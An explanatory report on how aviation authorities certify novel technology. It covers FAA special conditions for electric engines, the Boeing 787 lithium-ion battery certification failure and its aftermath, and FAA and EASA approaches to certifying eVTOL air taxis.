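The clearest argument about equivalence was over how rare hazardous engine effects, such as the engine breaking away from the aircraft, must be. The FAA first proposed to apply the turbine rule, which requires them to be "extremely remote", or no more than about one per 10 million flight hours. Safran, which was seeking approval of its own electric engine, pointed out that the same phrase means one per 100,000 hours for the smallest class of aeroplane. The proposed engine rule could therefore be 100 times stricter than the rule for the aircraft around it. EASA agreed and recommended tying the engine's safety targets to those of the intended aircraft, as its own special conditions do.

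The FAA answered that its conditions applied only to magniX, whose engines were not meant for the smallest aeroplanes. But it accepted the underlying point and removed the fixed rate. The final text requires magniX to consider the intended aircraft in its safety analysis. The acceptable failure rate can then depend, for example, on whether the aircraft has other engines or can still fly safely after losing power.

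This creates a new problem, because a company can sell the same engine to several aircraft manufacturers, and an engine that is reliable enough for one aircraft may not be reliable enough for another. The later conditions therefore require the engine maker to give the installer the engine's failure rates and its assumptions about the aircraft. In comments on the proposals for BETA and Safran, magniX complained that putting this information in the installation manual could expose proprietary information. The FAA kept the requirement but no longer specified that the information had to be in that manual.

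### What commenters can change

Eleven organisations and two individuals commented on the magniX proposal. They included potential competitors, the European and Canadian authorities, and magniX itself. Many of their suggestions led to changes:

- EASA wanted to treat rain as a normal flying condition, so the FAA added a requirement that rain must not cause a shutdown, power loss or erratic operation.
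- Rolls-Royce expected some electric engines to have pressurised cooling or lubrication, so the FAA added a strength requirement for the parts under pressure.
- An individual warned that bearing grease might deteriorate in ways that a certification programme would not reveal. In reply, the FAA said it would require a life limit for the lubricant if nobody dismantled the bearing after testing.

The comments the FAA accepted usually identified a hazard the draft had missed or a specific problem with its wording. The FAA rejected many others because another condition already covered the point. It also rejected requests that went beyond the magniX engines. When Canada's authority asked for rules on propeller controls, the FAA replied that the engines had no such controls. It left in-flight engine restart to the aircraft's certification. It also declined to add a cybersecurity condition because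 the problem was not specific to these engines and the FAA would address it elsewhere.

Commenters cannot use a special condition to change the general standards. In comments on magniX's proposed conditions, Rolls-Royce suggested extending an existing Part 33 rule on cooling instruments to electric engines. The FAA would not change Part 33 in that proceeding, but it put most of the same requirement into magniX's conditions.

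The FAA most often replied that the conditions applied only to magniX. This is a fair answer to a comment about a feature the magniX engines do not have, but a less satisfactory one to a comment about electric engines in general, because the FAA later used the same text to write the conditions for other manufacturers.

### How long the process took

The dates for four electric-engine projects show large differences:

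| Applicant | Application | Notice | Final text | Months from application to notice | Months from notice to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magniX | April 2019 | November 2020 | September 2021 | 19 | 10 |
| Safran | November 2020 | March 2024 | December 2024 | 40 | 9 |
| BETA | January 2022 | March 2024 | December 2024 | 25 | 9 |
| ZeroAvia | May 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 20 | 2 |

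The FAA does not explain these differences. Safran may have waited so long partly because its main application was in Europe. Safran asked the FAA to validate a type certificate that it was still seeking from EASA, so the FAA's work depended partly on a project that EASA was leading. The FAA also published the Safran and BETA notices within two weeks of each other, although Safran had applied 14 months before BETA, so it may well have prepared the two texts together.

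ZeroAvia's final conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), came only 69 days after the notice. A likely reason is that the FAA had already settled most of the recurring arguments in the earlier projects. The number of comments does not fully explain the speed, because the Safran proposal drew only four commenters, compared with 13 for magniX, but still took nine months to finalise.

ZeroAvia still waited 20 months for its notice, about as long as magniX had waited with no earlier text to follow. Having an earlier text seems to have saved time mainly after the notice was published. Some of the time before publication may have gone into developing the engine, since the FAA can't finish the draft until it knows enough about the design.

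### The first text as a template

The FAA has drawn on its special conditions for magniX when writing conditions for other manufacturers. Its *Special Conditions* (2024) for Safran list the magniX conditions as one of three sources, along with information about Safran's engine and a 2018 industry standard from ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards. The FAA used the magniX text and the same standard again for ZeroAvia. The magniX conditions end, however, with the standard statement that they are "not a rule of general applicability". Niles, in *FAA Sets Special Rules For magniX Electric Motors*, took this to mean that they were not a blueprint for other manufacturers.

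BETA's special conditions also keep the numbering of the magniX text. They skip from condition 30 to condition 32 because magniX's condition 31 concerned propellers with adjustable blades, which BETA's engine was not designed to use. The new condition on electrical systems became number 33.

Commenters also treated the first text, written for magniX's engines, as a precedent. Canada's authority asked why BETA's conditions lacked the failure-rate rule in the original magniX proposal. The FAA cited Safran's comment on that proposal, which had led it to remove the rule. magniX commented on the conditions for both BETA and Safran.

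The FAA changed the template when a new design required it or someone made a good argument for it. For example, Ampaire, a company developing hybrid-electric aircraft, pointed out that the proposed endurance test for Safran seemed to require proof that every engine could generate electricity as well as use it. Some electric engines may not be able to generate it, and the FAA adopted Ampaire's wording.

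Reusing a text can also bring back mistakes that were corrected for an earlier applicant. The BETA notice stated that the engine had to comply with aircraft noise rules. Two commenters objected that those rules apply to the aircraft, not the engine, and the FAA removed the statement in December 2024. A similar statement appeared in the background sections of both the Safran extension and ZeroAvia's final conditions in 2026. It probably had little practical effect because it was not among the numbered conditions.

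Later applicants may therefore do best to object to a requirement when the FAA first proposes it for another company, although the FAA can then dismiss comments about their own designs as irrelevant. If they wait until the FAA proposes conditions for them, they may have to argue against wording that it has already adopted for several competitors. The FAA says that special conditions may develop into a general standard as it gains experience, which would give all manufacturers a chance to comment on the same rule.

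## How compliance was shown for the Boeing 787 lithium-ion battery

A special condition sets requirements for a design, and the applicant must prove that the design meets them. That proof failed for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The FAA recognised early that the batteries were novel and wrote a special condition against the kind of failure that later happened, but the tests it agreed on with Boeing did not cover that failure. In January 2013, sixteen months after Boeing delivered the first 787, two of the batteries overheated within nine days of each other.

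Each 787 has two large batteries of the same model. The main battery powers selected electrical equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a generator in the tail. Each battery weighs about 28 kilograms and has eight cells in an aluminium case. The cells contain a flammable liquid electrolyte. If a cell becomes hot enough, its own chemical reactions can heat it further until it bursts its vent and releases smoke, gas and electrolyte. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and the heat can trigger it in neighbouring cells. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to design and make the battery.

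### From the first meeting to the final text

According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the first of the two events, Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA reviewed its battery rules, which dated from 1965 apart from later additions for nickel-cadmium batteries, and found that they did not cover several ways lithium-ion batteries can fail.

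The FAA set out the problem with lithium-ion batteries in issue paper SE-9 in March 2006. Makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had already had safety problems with these batteries, including overcharging, excessive discharge and flammable components. The FAA also noted that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to thermal runaway.

In November 2006 GS Yuasa tested what would happen if one cell short-circuited internally. In January 2007 the FAA approved a revised certification plan for the electrical system, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. The FAA proposed the special conditions three months later, in April, and published the final version in October. By the time the public could comment on the requirements, Boeing and the FAA had already chosen most of the tests. The order of events may have made no difference,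 because Boeing had to keep the plan up to date and the FAA did not change its draft.

### The nine conditions

Special Conditions 25-359-SC replaced four paragraphs of the ordinary battery rule for the 787's lithium-ion batteries. In shortened form, the FAA required the following:

1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and after any failure of the charging or monitoring system that Boeing has not shown to be extremely remote. Such a failure must not cause an explosion.
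2. The design must "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".
3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up in hazardous quantities inside the aircraft, either in normal operation or after any failure not shown to be extremely remote.
4. The installation must meet the existing rule on fires fed by flammable fluids.
5. Corrosive fluids or gases that escape must not damage nearby structure, systems or wiring enough to cause a major or more severe failure.
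6. The installation must prevent hazardous effects from the most heat that the battery can produce when it, or any of its cells, short-circuits.
7. An automatic system must control the charging rate, and another must disconnect the battery from its charger if the battery overheats or fails.
8. The crew must receive a warning if a battery needed for safe operation has too little charge for the aircraft to depart.
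9. The maintenance instructions must cover regular checks of capacity and the storage of spare batteries.

The FAA had never applied the rule in condition 4 to the batteries of large airliners, because the electrolytes in older battery types do not burn. Most of the 787's conditions resembled ones the FAA had adopted for the Airbus A380 in December 2006.

Condition 2 is the most important for what followed. Conditions 1 and 3 make an exception for extremely remote failures, but condition 2 has no exceptions and applies whatever the cause. Condition 6 also mentions short circuits in individual cells. The FAA's written conditions therefore covered the failure that occurred in 2013.

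The conditions did not specify any test. Condition 2 also left open whether a single cell in thermal runaway would violate it or the heat would have to spread through the battery. The answer depended on what Boeing and the FAA agreed later.

### The pilots' comments

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, was the only organisation to comment on the FAA's proposal. It supported the proposal provided the FAA dealt with its concerns about fire and fumes. It attached a 2006 FAA study showing that a fairly small fire could heat a lithium-ion cell until it vented, and that the escaping electrolyte ignited easily.

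- On condition 3, the union wanted a design that kept explosive or toxic gases out of the cabin, along with crew procedures in case they got in. The FAA replied that the condition already kept such gases below hazardous quantities everywhere on the aircraft, and that crews would need no extra training.
- On condition 4, it asked for a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. It later explained that its main point was that no fire was acceptable and that the FAA should insist on prevention. The FAA said that it shared the concern and that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires.
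- On condition 7, it asked what would protect the battery if the automatic disconnection failed. The FAA considered that conditions 1, 2, 6 and 7 already dealt with this.
- On condition 8, it asked who would see the low-charge warning and how crews would be trained. The FAA left both questions to its later evaluation of the flight deck.

The FAA made no changes in response to the union's suggestions. Accepting them would not have added the missing test, because the union had not asked how Boeing would prove that it met condition 2. But the union's concern about the cabin was justified. When the APU battery failed in Boston, smoke reached the cabin because the valves that should have directed it overboard had lost power. The APU was the aircraft's only source of electricity at the time, and it had shut down when its battery failed.

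### Why the plan had no short-circuit test

Boeing had said in issue paper SE-9 that its certification tests would show that the design removed the possibility of internal short circuits. But the plan the FAA approved in January 2007 did not include a test in which engineers deliberately caused one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA written before the final report, explains why Boeing and the FAA came to think such a test unnecessary.

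At a hearing in April 2013, Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had applied condition 2 only to failures in which a cell vented with both smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could produce an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. On this reading, Boeing could comply by making overcharging almost impossible.

Boeing's safety assessment, completed in September 2009, followed the same reasoning. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic but smoke without fire as only hazardous, a class whose probability limit is 100 times as high. It identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire and required several layers of protection against it. It listed internal short circuits as a cause of smoke without fire.

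The evidence for that placement came mainly from GS Yuasa's test in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail through the case of one cell in a fully charged battery to short-circuit the cell. It heated up and released smoke. The cells beside it became warmer but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would affect only one cell and that the aircraft's ventilation could handle the smoke.

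This was a single test of a preproduction battery whose vents were arranged differently from those in the final design. GS Yuasa ran it at about the temperature of the electronics bay in a typical flight, although the battery could operate at up to 70°C. The battery case was not electrically grounded, whereas in the aircraft it is connected to the electrical return network. If a damaged cell touches a grounded case, a large current can flow through the metal and add heat. GS Yuasa ran the test to learn about the design, and the FAA had not required it as proof of compliance. Boeing nevertheless used the result to decide which formal tests it needed.

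The formal tests could not correct the mistake. GS Yuasa short-circuited the battery from outside, overcharged it for 25 hours and discharged it to zero volts, all at 70°C, without causing thermal runaway. These tests were severe checks of the protections against outside faults, but because no cell went into runaway, they could not show whether runaway would spread from one cell to others.

Two battery failures during development might have raised doubts. In November 2006 a 787 development battery caught fire at the company developing the charger. Investigators suspected that a cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other cell had then been overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, most likely because repeated deep discharge and rapid recharging had caused an internal short circuit. The FAA knew of both events. Each led to a redesign,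 but the changes mainly protected the battery from improper charging, in line with the existing belief about the source of danger. A Boeing representative later cited the 2009 event as evidence that runaway did not spread, although the test was not designed to investigate that.

### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. The passengers and crew had left when cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic opened the electronics bay and saw two flames about three inches long at the front of the auxiliary power unit (APU) battery. He tried to put them out with an extinguisher but couldn't. Firefighters needed about an hour and 40 minutes to bring the fire under control, and one of them received a minor burn to the neck. The aircraft had been in service for less than three weeks and had flown 169 hours, with no warning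 of a battery problem.

On 16 January the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed during a flight within Japan. The pilots received a smoke warning after climbing above 32,000 feet and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Four of the 137 people on board had minor injuries from the evacuation slides.

The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery led to thermal runaway, which spread through the battery. It found no sign of overcharging. Japanese investigators reached a similar conclusion about the Takamatsu battery.

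Nobody established what caused the short circuits. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles in the cells' tightly wound layers and let in metal debris, either of which can cause a short circuit. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, objected that nobody had found such debris in the Boston battery, and it wanted the NTSB to state in its formal findings that the root cause was unknown. This dispute has little bearing on the certification failure, because Boeing had to show that the battery would behave safely after an internal short circuit, whatever the cause.

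### The tests of 2014

In March 2014 the NTSB repeated the nail test on two 787 batteries and varied the conditions. The Japan Transport Safety Board tested three more. With GS Yuasa's original test, the results were:

| Test | Case grounded? | Approximate temperature | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | 10–15°C | No |
| NTSB, 2014 | Yes, by one wire | 11–14°C | No, but current arced between the cell and the case |
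| NTSB, 2014 | No | 70°C | Yes, to all eight cells |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes, with the charger connected | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes, with the charger connected | 70°C | Yes |

Heat clearly made a difference, since runaway spread in both tests at 70°C. Grounding probably did too. In the Japanese tests at 30°C, runaway spread only in the grounded battery. In the NTSB's cooler test, the ground wire melted through within 30 seconds and cut off the current. That battery also lacked some of the aircraft's electrical paths to ground. Neither NTSB test fully reproduced the Boston failure, in which the battery arced and runaway spread at a normal bay temperature.

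GS Yuasa's result was therefore probably genuine but applied only to mild conditions. There were too few tests to show exactly how temperature, grounding and chance combined. That uncertainty is an argument against relying on a single test, as Boeing did.

The way engineers start the short circuit also affects the outcome. In separate tests on single cells, the NTSB started short circuits with a nail, a dent in the cell case or a small heating pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C, depending on the method. An applicant could therefore include a short-circuit test in its plan and still underestimate the danger by choosing a method that produces lower temperatures.

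The approved temperature range was another weakness. Boeing had set the battery's upper limit at 70°C, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. In tests for the NTSB, the lithium-ion cells began to self-heat at about 62°C. The BEA disputed this figure because the equipment could not reliably measure such slow heating, and considered the readings meaningful only from about 85°C. If the NTSB was right, the new design kept an assumption from the old technology despite the FAA's special conditions.

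### The predicted and observed failure rates

Boeing had predicted that a cell in a 787 battery would vent about once in ten million flight hours. When the Takamatsu battery failed, the 50 aircraft in service had flown a total of 51,662 hours. Two ventings in that time amount to about one every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

Two events are enough to reject the prediction, though too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events so soon would have been well below one in 10,000.

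GS Yuasa based its prediction on about 14,000 industrial cells it had made to a similar design, none of which had failed. With no failures to count, the company estimated the failure rate statistically, which the NTSB accepted as normal industry practice. Applying that estimate to an airliner was the weak step, because the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used or of their surroundings. The industrial cells, for example, did not go through repeated changes of altitude.

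Boeing underestimated both how often a cell would vent and how much damage would follow, and each mistake made the other seem less important. Because venting seemed rare and its effects mild, another expensive test did not appear necessary.

### Responsibility for the missing test

The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to Boeing's failure to include design requirements that would limit the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and to the FAA's failure to notice the omission during certification.

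Boeing's safety assessment depended on the assumption that runaway would not spread, but Boeing did not state this assumption explicitly or justify it for all operating conditions. The draft guidance that Boeing said it was following called for extra caution in the analysis or design when a critical assumption could not be fully justified. Boeing could have assumed that runaway would spread, then either designed the battery to withstand it or run more tests to rule it out. Boeing's authorised representatives, who made findings on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA's own engineers both reviewed the assessment and missed the problem.

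None of the documents that Boeing agreed to deliver linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and test results. The battery's technical specification had no requirement for its performance with one cell in thermal runaway, so a reviewer checking the tests against the specification would not have found anything missing. The NTSB found no discussion of the assumption in the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the lack of clear links in the documents had probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see the need for a runaway test.

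FAA engineers considered the battery novel enough to need nine special conditions, but the agency's Seattle office regarded it as a backup system and did not class it as a critical component. As a result, the automated process that selects suppliers for evaluation did not pick GS Yuasa. Neither the FAA nor Boeing audited GS Yuasa's battery factory before the fires.

A sound requirement can thus have an unsound means of compliance. Condition 2 covered the hazard, and stricter wording alone would not have corrected the belief that only overcharging mattered. But the wording contributed to the problem, because it is difficult to prove by testing that an event can never happen, and Boeing and the FAA made the condition manageable by reading it narrowly. A requirement to force one cell into runaway and show that the aircraft remained safe would have covered less but been much harder to misread.

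### Grounding and redesign

The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet on 16 January 2013, after both Japanese operators had voluntarily stopped flying theirs. Other authorities followed, and the grounding lasted more than three months.

Boeing could not identify the cause of the short circuits, but it narrowed the possibilities to four or five and changed the design to address them all. It also assumed that a cell might still fail. The changes worked at three levels:

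- To make a cell failure less likely, Boeing improved the cells' electrical insulation and the drainage inside the case, reduced the range of voltages at which the battery operated, and tightened manufacturing and acceptance tests.
- To keep a failure from spreading, it added insulation between the cells and vents in the battery case.
- To protect the aircraft if the whole battery failed, it put the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas overboard.

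The special conditions had not required the steel enclosure. Boeing's tests before the aircraft returned to service were consistent with what the NTSB later recommended. The FAA approved the redesign plan in March 2013 and the modifications in April. By 5 June all 50 aircraft had the new batteries.

In January 2014 a cell in one of the redesigned batteries overheated and vented on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport. Preliminary information indicated that only one cell had failed and that the enclosure had held the escaped electrolyte. The effects were much milder than those of the Boston fire. The failure suggests that designers may be unable to meet condition 2 if it applies to each individual cell.

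### The defence of the process

At a congressional hearing in June 2013, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Margaret Gilligan, argued that the system had worked (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents*, 2013). The FAA requires manufacturers to assume that parts will fail and to design the aircraft so that it can still land safely. She said that one layer of protection failed over Japan, but the other safeguards and the pilots' training brought everyone down safely.

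The battery failures killed nobody. In Boston, heat and expelled material damaged an equipment rack and a floor panel but none of the main structure. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing reported that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety, though the team was reviewing its own organisations' work.

The absence of deaths is fairly weak evidence that the original battery was safe enough. Boeing had classed a battery fire as catastrophic, and the battery that produced visible flames was in a parked aircraft with firefighters nearby. The 137 people on the flight over Japan were in more danger than the certification was supposed to allow, even though the crew landed safely.

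The defence is stronger if it covers the whole system, including supervision in service, and not only the original approval. Certification had missed the hazard, but airlines and authorities noticed the failures quickly. The consequences were limited because the FAA could then ground every US-registered 787 until Boeing had changed the battery.

### Outside experts and new tests

The NTSB sent the FAA five recommendations in May 2014. It asked the FAA to develop a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the worst-case conditions. All new designs with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries would have to pass this test. The NTSB also asked the FAA to work with battery specialists on the best way to start a short circuit, and to check whether batteries already in service needed more testing. The Boeing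 737 and 777 and the Airbus A380 had lithium-ion batteries under the same special conditions, but the FAA had agreed on the means of compliance separately for each.

The fifth recommendation was to set up a panel of independent experts, where practicable, to advise on certifying new technology. The FAA had consulted members of an industry committee on aircraft batteries, but that committee included Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa. FAA staff relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to choose the tests. By 2000, researchers working on batteries for electric cars had already found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could spread to other cells and produce smoke and fire. The NTSB thought these researchers might have helped the FAA see that it needed a short-circuit test.

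Such advice has to come early because manufacturers fix the main features of a design years before certification ends, and changing them later is slow and expensive. Outside experts would probably have questioned the claim that only overcharging was dangerous. They might not have settled the matter, because specialists still disagreed in 2014 about how best to simulate an internal short circuit.

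Gilligan had accepted much of this a year earlier. She told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the FAA had learned a great deal from battery experts Boeing brought in after the fires, and that it needed better ways to reach specialists outside aviation. She also thought it made sense for people outside a certification project to review it periodically for overlooked assumptions.

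In its final report in November 2014, the NTSB added recommendations on the certification process. It asked the FAA to train its engineers to check that applicants had identified and justified their assumptions. It also asked the FAA to write guidance on linking each special condition to the evidence that the design meets it, and to require applicants to discuss their key assumptions with the agency at planning meetings whenever a design involved special conditions.

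The FAA had replied to the first five recommendations in August 2014. It was helping to revise the industry standard for aircraft lithium batteries to include a test with one cell in thermal runaway. Until the revision was ready, it would use issue papers to tell applicants which tests and analyses it would accept. It was also reviewing earlier approvals and arranging internal meetings about the expert panel. The NTSB found these responses acceptable but kept all five recommendations open. It was concerned that a standard for the battery alone might again overlook the effects of installing the battery in an aircraft.

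### Lithium-battery conditions in 2026

The FAA still writes special conditions for lithium batteries one project at a time. In May 2026 it issued a set for several versions of the Airbus C-212, a transport aircraft that Xtreme Avionics was modifying. The battery provides backup power for a single cockpit display, a much smaller role than that of the 787's main battery. Even so, the US Department of Transportation describes it as a novel or unusual feature, as the FAA described the 787's batteries in 2007. The main difference is that this time the FAA issued the final text before taking comments, as it did for the modified Boeing 757.

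The requirements also still cover much the same subjects. In March 2026, the FAA set conditions for emergency-lighting batteries in some Textron business jets. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *New FAA Certification Rules for Textron Jets*, they include fire protection under the same rule as in 2007, limits on corrosion and heat damage, warnings to the crew about failures and low charge, and automatic disconnection. All of these correspond to items on the 787's list.

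This continuity suggests that the lessons of the 787 are mainly about the means of compliance. Gilligan told Congress in 2013 that the tests Boeing had run on the redesigned battery would become the standard for judging other aircraft batteries. Applicants can therefore need very different evidence to meet two sets of similarly worded conditions.

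## What authorities do when the whole aircraft is new

The special conditions for the 787's batteries replaced four paragraphs of a rulebook that otherwise suited the aircraft. Some aircraft don't fit any existing rulebook that closely. An airship, for example, floats instead of flying on wings, so many requirements in the aeroplane standards would make no sense for it. The FAA treats such aircraft as a "special class" and assembles a complete set of requirements from existing standards and new text.

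The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* sets out two routes to certification. Under the ordinary route, 14 CFR 21.17(a), an applicant must meet the published standards for the aircraft's category and any special conditions. Paragraph 21.17(b) covers gliders, airships and "other nonconventional aircraft" that have no standards of their own. For these aircraft, the FAA selects suitable portions of its rules for aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers, or writes criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

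On the ordinary route, the existing standards apply from the start, but no design standard applies to a special class aircraft until the FAA selects it.

### Aeroplane or powered-lift

Electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, which several companies want to use as air taxis, could plausibly have followed either route. The JAS4-1, made by the Californian company Joby, carries a pilot and four passengers. It has a conventional wing and six electric engines that tilt, so it takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

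The FAA defined a category for such aircraft, "powered-lift", in 1997. It created a pilot rating for the category but never wrote airworthiness standards or operating rules. According to *DOT*, FLYING magazine's account of a government audit, this gap divided the agency's staff when eVTOL companies began to apply for certification.

One group wanted to certify winged eVTOLs as small aeroplanes under Part 23, with special conditions for their unusual features. Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* reports that the group favoured this route because the FAA had recently rewritten Part 23 to state safety objectives instead of detailed designs, partly to accommodate new technology. Its other reasons were that these aircraft fly like aeroplanes most of the time and that the aeroplane route looked like the fastest way into service. The other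 group, which included managers, engineers and lawyers, answered that the aircraft plainly met the definition of powered-lift and so belonged in the special class.

The first group prevailed for several years. In May 2020, Joby became the first eVTOL company to sign a certification basis under Part 23, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment*. In 2021 the FAA even tried to abolish the powered-lift category.

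In spring 2022, after changes in senior staff, the FAA reversed its decision and put winged eVTOLs in the special class. AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* linked the decision to pilot training, because pilots would need to learn to switch between helicopter and aeroplane flight. An aeroplane certificate with special conditions could have covered the tilting engines, but it would not have settled who was qualified to fly the aircraft.

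### What the inspector general found

In an audit published in 2023, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had made limited progress for more than four years in deciding which route to use, and that the change had surprised the industry. The office attributed much of the internal disagreement to the lack of powered-lift standards and to poor management and communication.

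The audit described the harm mainly as lost time and repeated work. According to FLYING, the FAA had to reissue certification bases to Joby, its competitor Archer and the German company Lilium. Some applicants feared that a delay in the United States would also disrupt their plans in other countries.

The FAA also fell behind on rules that depended on the aircraft's category. In 2017 it began amending its rules so that powered-lift aircraft could carry paying passengers, but it dropped the work in 2021 and restarted it in December 2022. Technical staff told the auditors that finishing it the first time would have kept the agency on schedule. Pilots needed experience in civilian powered-lift aircraft to qualify, but the FAA had never certified such an aircraft. The FAA later adopted a separate rule on pilot certification and flight operations.

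The auditors also found that the dispute had damaged morale. Seven of the ten employees they asked were frustrated by what they saw as managers' insistence on the aeroplane route. In a 2021 internal survey, some staff said they were afraid to raise problems.

The FAA accepted all four of the audit's recommendations but disputed its account of the internal discussions, saying they "did not adversely affect the applicants' programs". Joby's case does not show whether that is right. The company lost a certification basis it had already signed, and the final replacement came almost four years after that signing. But it kept developing the aircraft in the meantime, and in late 2026 it still had flight tests to complete.

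### Eight years of the Joby project

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2018 | Joby applies for a type certificate |
| May 2020 | Joby and the FAA sign a certification basis under Part 23 |
| Spring 2022 | The FAA moves winged eVTOLs to the special class |
| 14 June 2022 | New reference date for the standards, after the three-year application expires and the FAA extends it |
| 8 November 2022 | The FAA publishes proposed criteria |
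| 8 March 2024 | The FAA publishes final criteria |
| November 2026 | Joby has no type certificate and has announced no date for one |

Joby expected to spend the first half of 2027 training FAA pilots and doing more of its own flight tests before the FAA's pilots began the official ones (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Joby had announced the final stage of certification a year earlier (Joby Aviation, 2025, *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft*).

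The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the JAS4-1 combine rules from Part 23 and the engine and propeller standards with new requirements specific to this aircraft. Forty-six commenters responded to the proposal, and several of their objections concerned terms the FAA had carried over from the old rules.

"Loss of thrust" was the most important of these. Older standards use the phrase to mean that an engine has stopped, which was a reasonable worst case for a conventional aircraft. On the JAS4-1, a computer steers partly by varying the thrust of six engines. A fault could make an engine push harder than the pilot commanded, or leave it tilted at the wrong angle. The FAA concluded that the assumptions behind the old term no longer held, so it defined a "critical change of thrust" that covers both amount and direction, and used consistent wording throughout the criteria.

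An aeroplane that loses all power can glide, and a helicopter can descend with its rotor turning freely in the air. The FAA also had to find an equivalent for the JAS4-1. The final criteria require it to be capable of a "controlled emergency landing", in which it can still be steered to a landing area and protect its occupants from serious injury, even if the landing damages the aircraft.

Airbus, EASA, the Air Line Pilots Association and others wanted a higher standard than the FAA had proposed. The FAA responded by creating two levels of approval. At the "essential" level, the aircraft must be able to keep flying and land safely after a failure, but not necessarily at a planned site. At the optional "increased" level, it must be able to reach its destination or a planned alternative after any failure that the company has not shown to be extremely improbable.

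### The 2025 advisory circular

Because the special class has no common standards, the FAA at first wrote separate criteria for each model. It published *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Archer's M001 two months after the criteria for Joby's aircraft. In July 2025 it drew on its experience with these projects to issue a standard set of criteria in an appendix to *Type Certification*, its advisory circular on powered-lift.

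The standard criteria cover aircraft that weigh no more than 12,500 pounds (5,670 kg), carry up to six passengers and use battery-powered engines to drive propellers. If the criteria suit a design without additions or changes, the FAA no longer has to publish them for comment for that project. The circular is not binding, so an applicant may propose different criteria, but the FAA must then invite public comment on the differences. This gives companies a reason to keep their designs close to those the FAA already knows.

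The circular also rules out special conditions for special classes. If the standard criteria don't cover a "unique, novel, or unusual" feature, the FAA adds criteria to the aircraft's own set. The work is much the same as for a special condition under a different legal label, except that staff can now compare a new eVTOL with criteria written for eVTOLs instead of with rules for aeroplanes.

Two large matters remain open for each project: the means of compliance, which the FAA accepts design by design, and how much the aircraft must fly to show that its systems are reliable. Because powered-lift aircraft have no service record, the FAA expects at least 300 flight hours, but may accept bench testing in place of some of them.

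### EASA's common rulebook

EASA faced the same question in 2017. It decided that neither its aeroplane nor its helicopter standards were sufficient, and wrote one set of requirements for the whole class. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024), a paper by an EASA official, reports that the agency published a proposal in October 2018, received more than 1,000 comments and issued the first version in July 2019. That version came out almost five years before the FAA finished Joby's criteria.

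EASA calls SC-VTOL a special condition, although it covers everything from structures to the flight manual. The agency considered treating winged aircraft separately but decided against it because it wanted the same rules for all designs that do the same job. It also saw no workable threshold for separating them, since rotor ducts and large tail surfaces produce lift too. The FAA had first planned to make a similar distinction, putting winged eVTOLs in one category and some helicopter-like ones in another.

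SC-VTOL has two categories. An aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over congested areas must meet Category Enhanced, which requires it to reach a suitable landing site after a failure. Other aircraft can meet Category Basic, which requires only a controlled emergency landing. The FAA declined to adopt SC-VTOL and does not tie its own two levels to particular uses. It decides how an operator may use the aircraft in a separate step, after approving the design.

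**The safety target.** In Category Enhanced, each catastrophic failure must be no more likely than one in a billion flight hours, the same as for an airliner. To choose this figure, EASA compared simulated eVTOL flights within a city with other ways to travel in the EU:

| Mode of transport | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres |
|---|---|
| eVTOL, limit of 1 in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷) | 83 |
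| Motorcycle or other powered two-wheeler | 37 |
| eVTOL, limit of 1 in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸) | 8.3 |
| Car | 2.7 |
| eVTOL, limit of 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹) | 0.83 |
| Bus or coach | 0.23 |
| Train | 0.10 |
| Airline | 0.06 |

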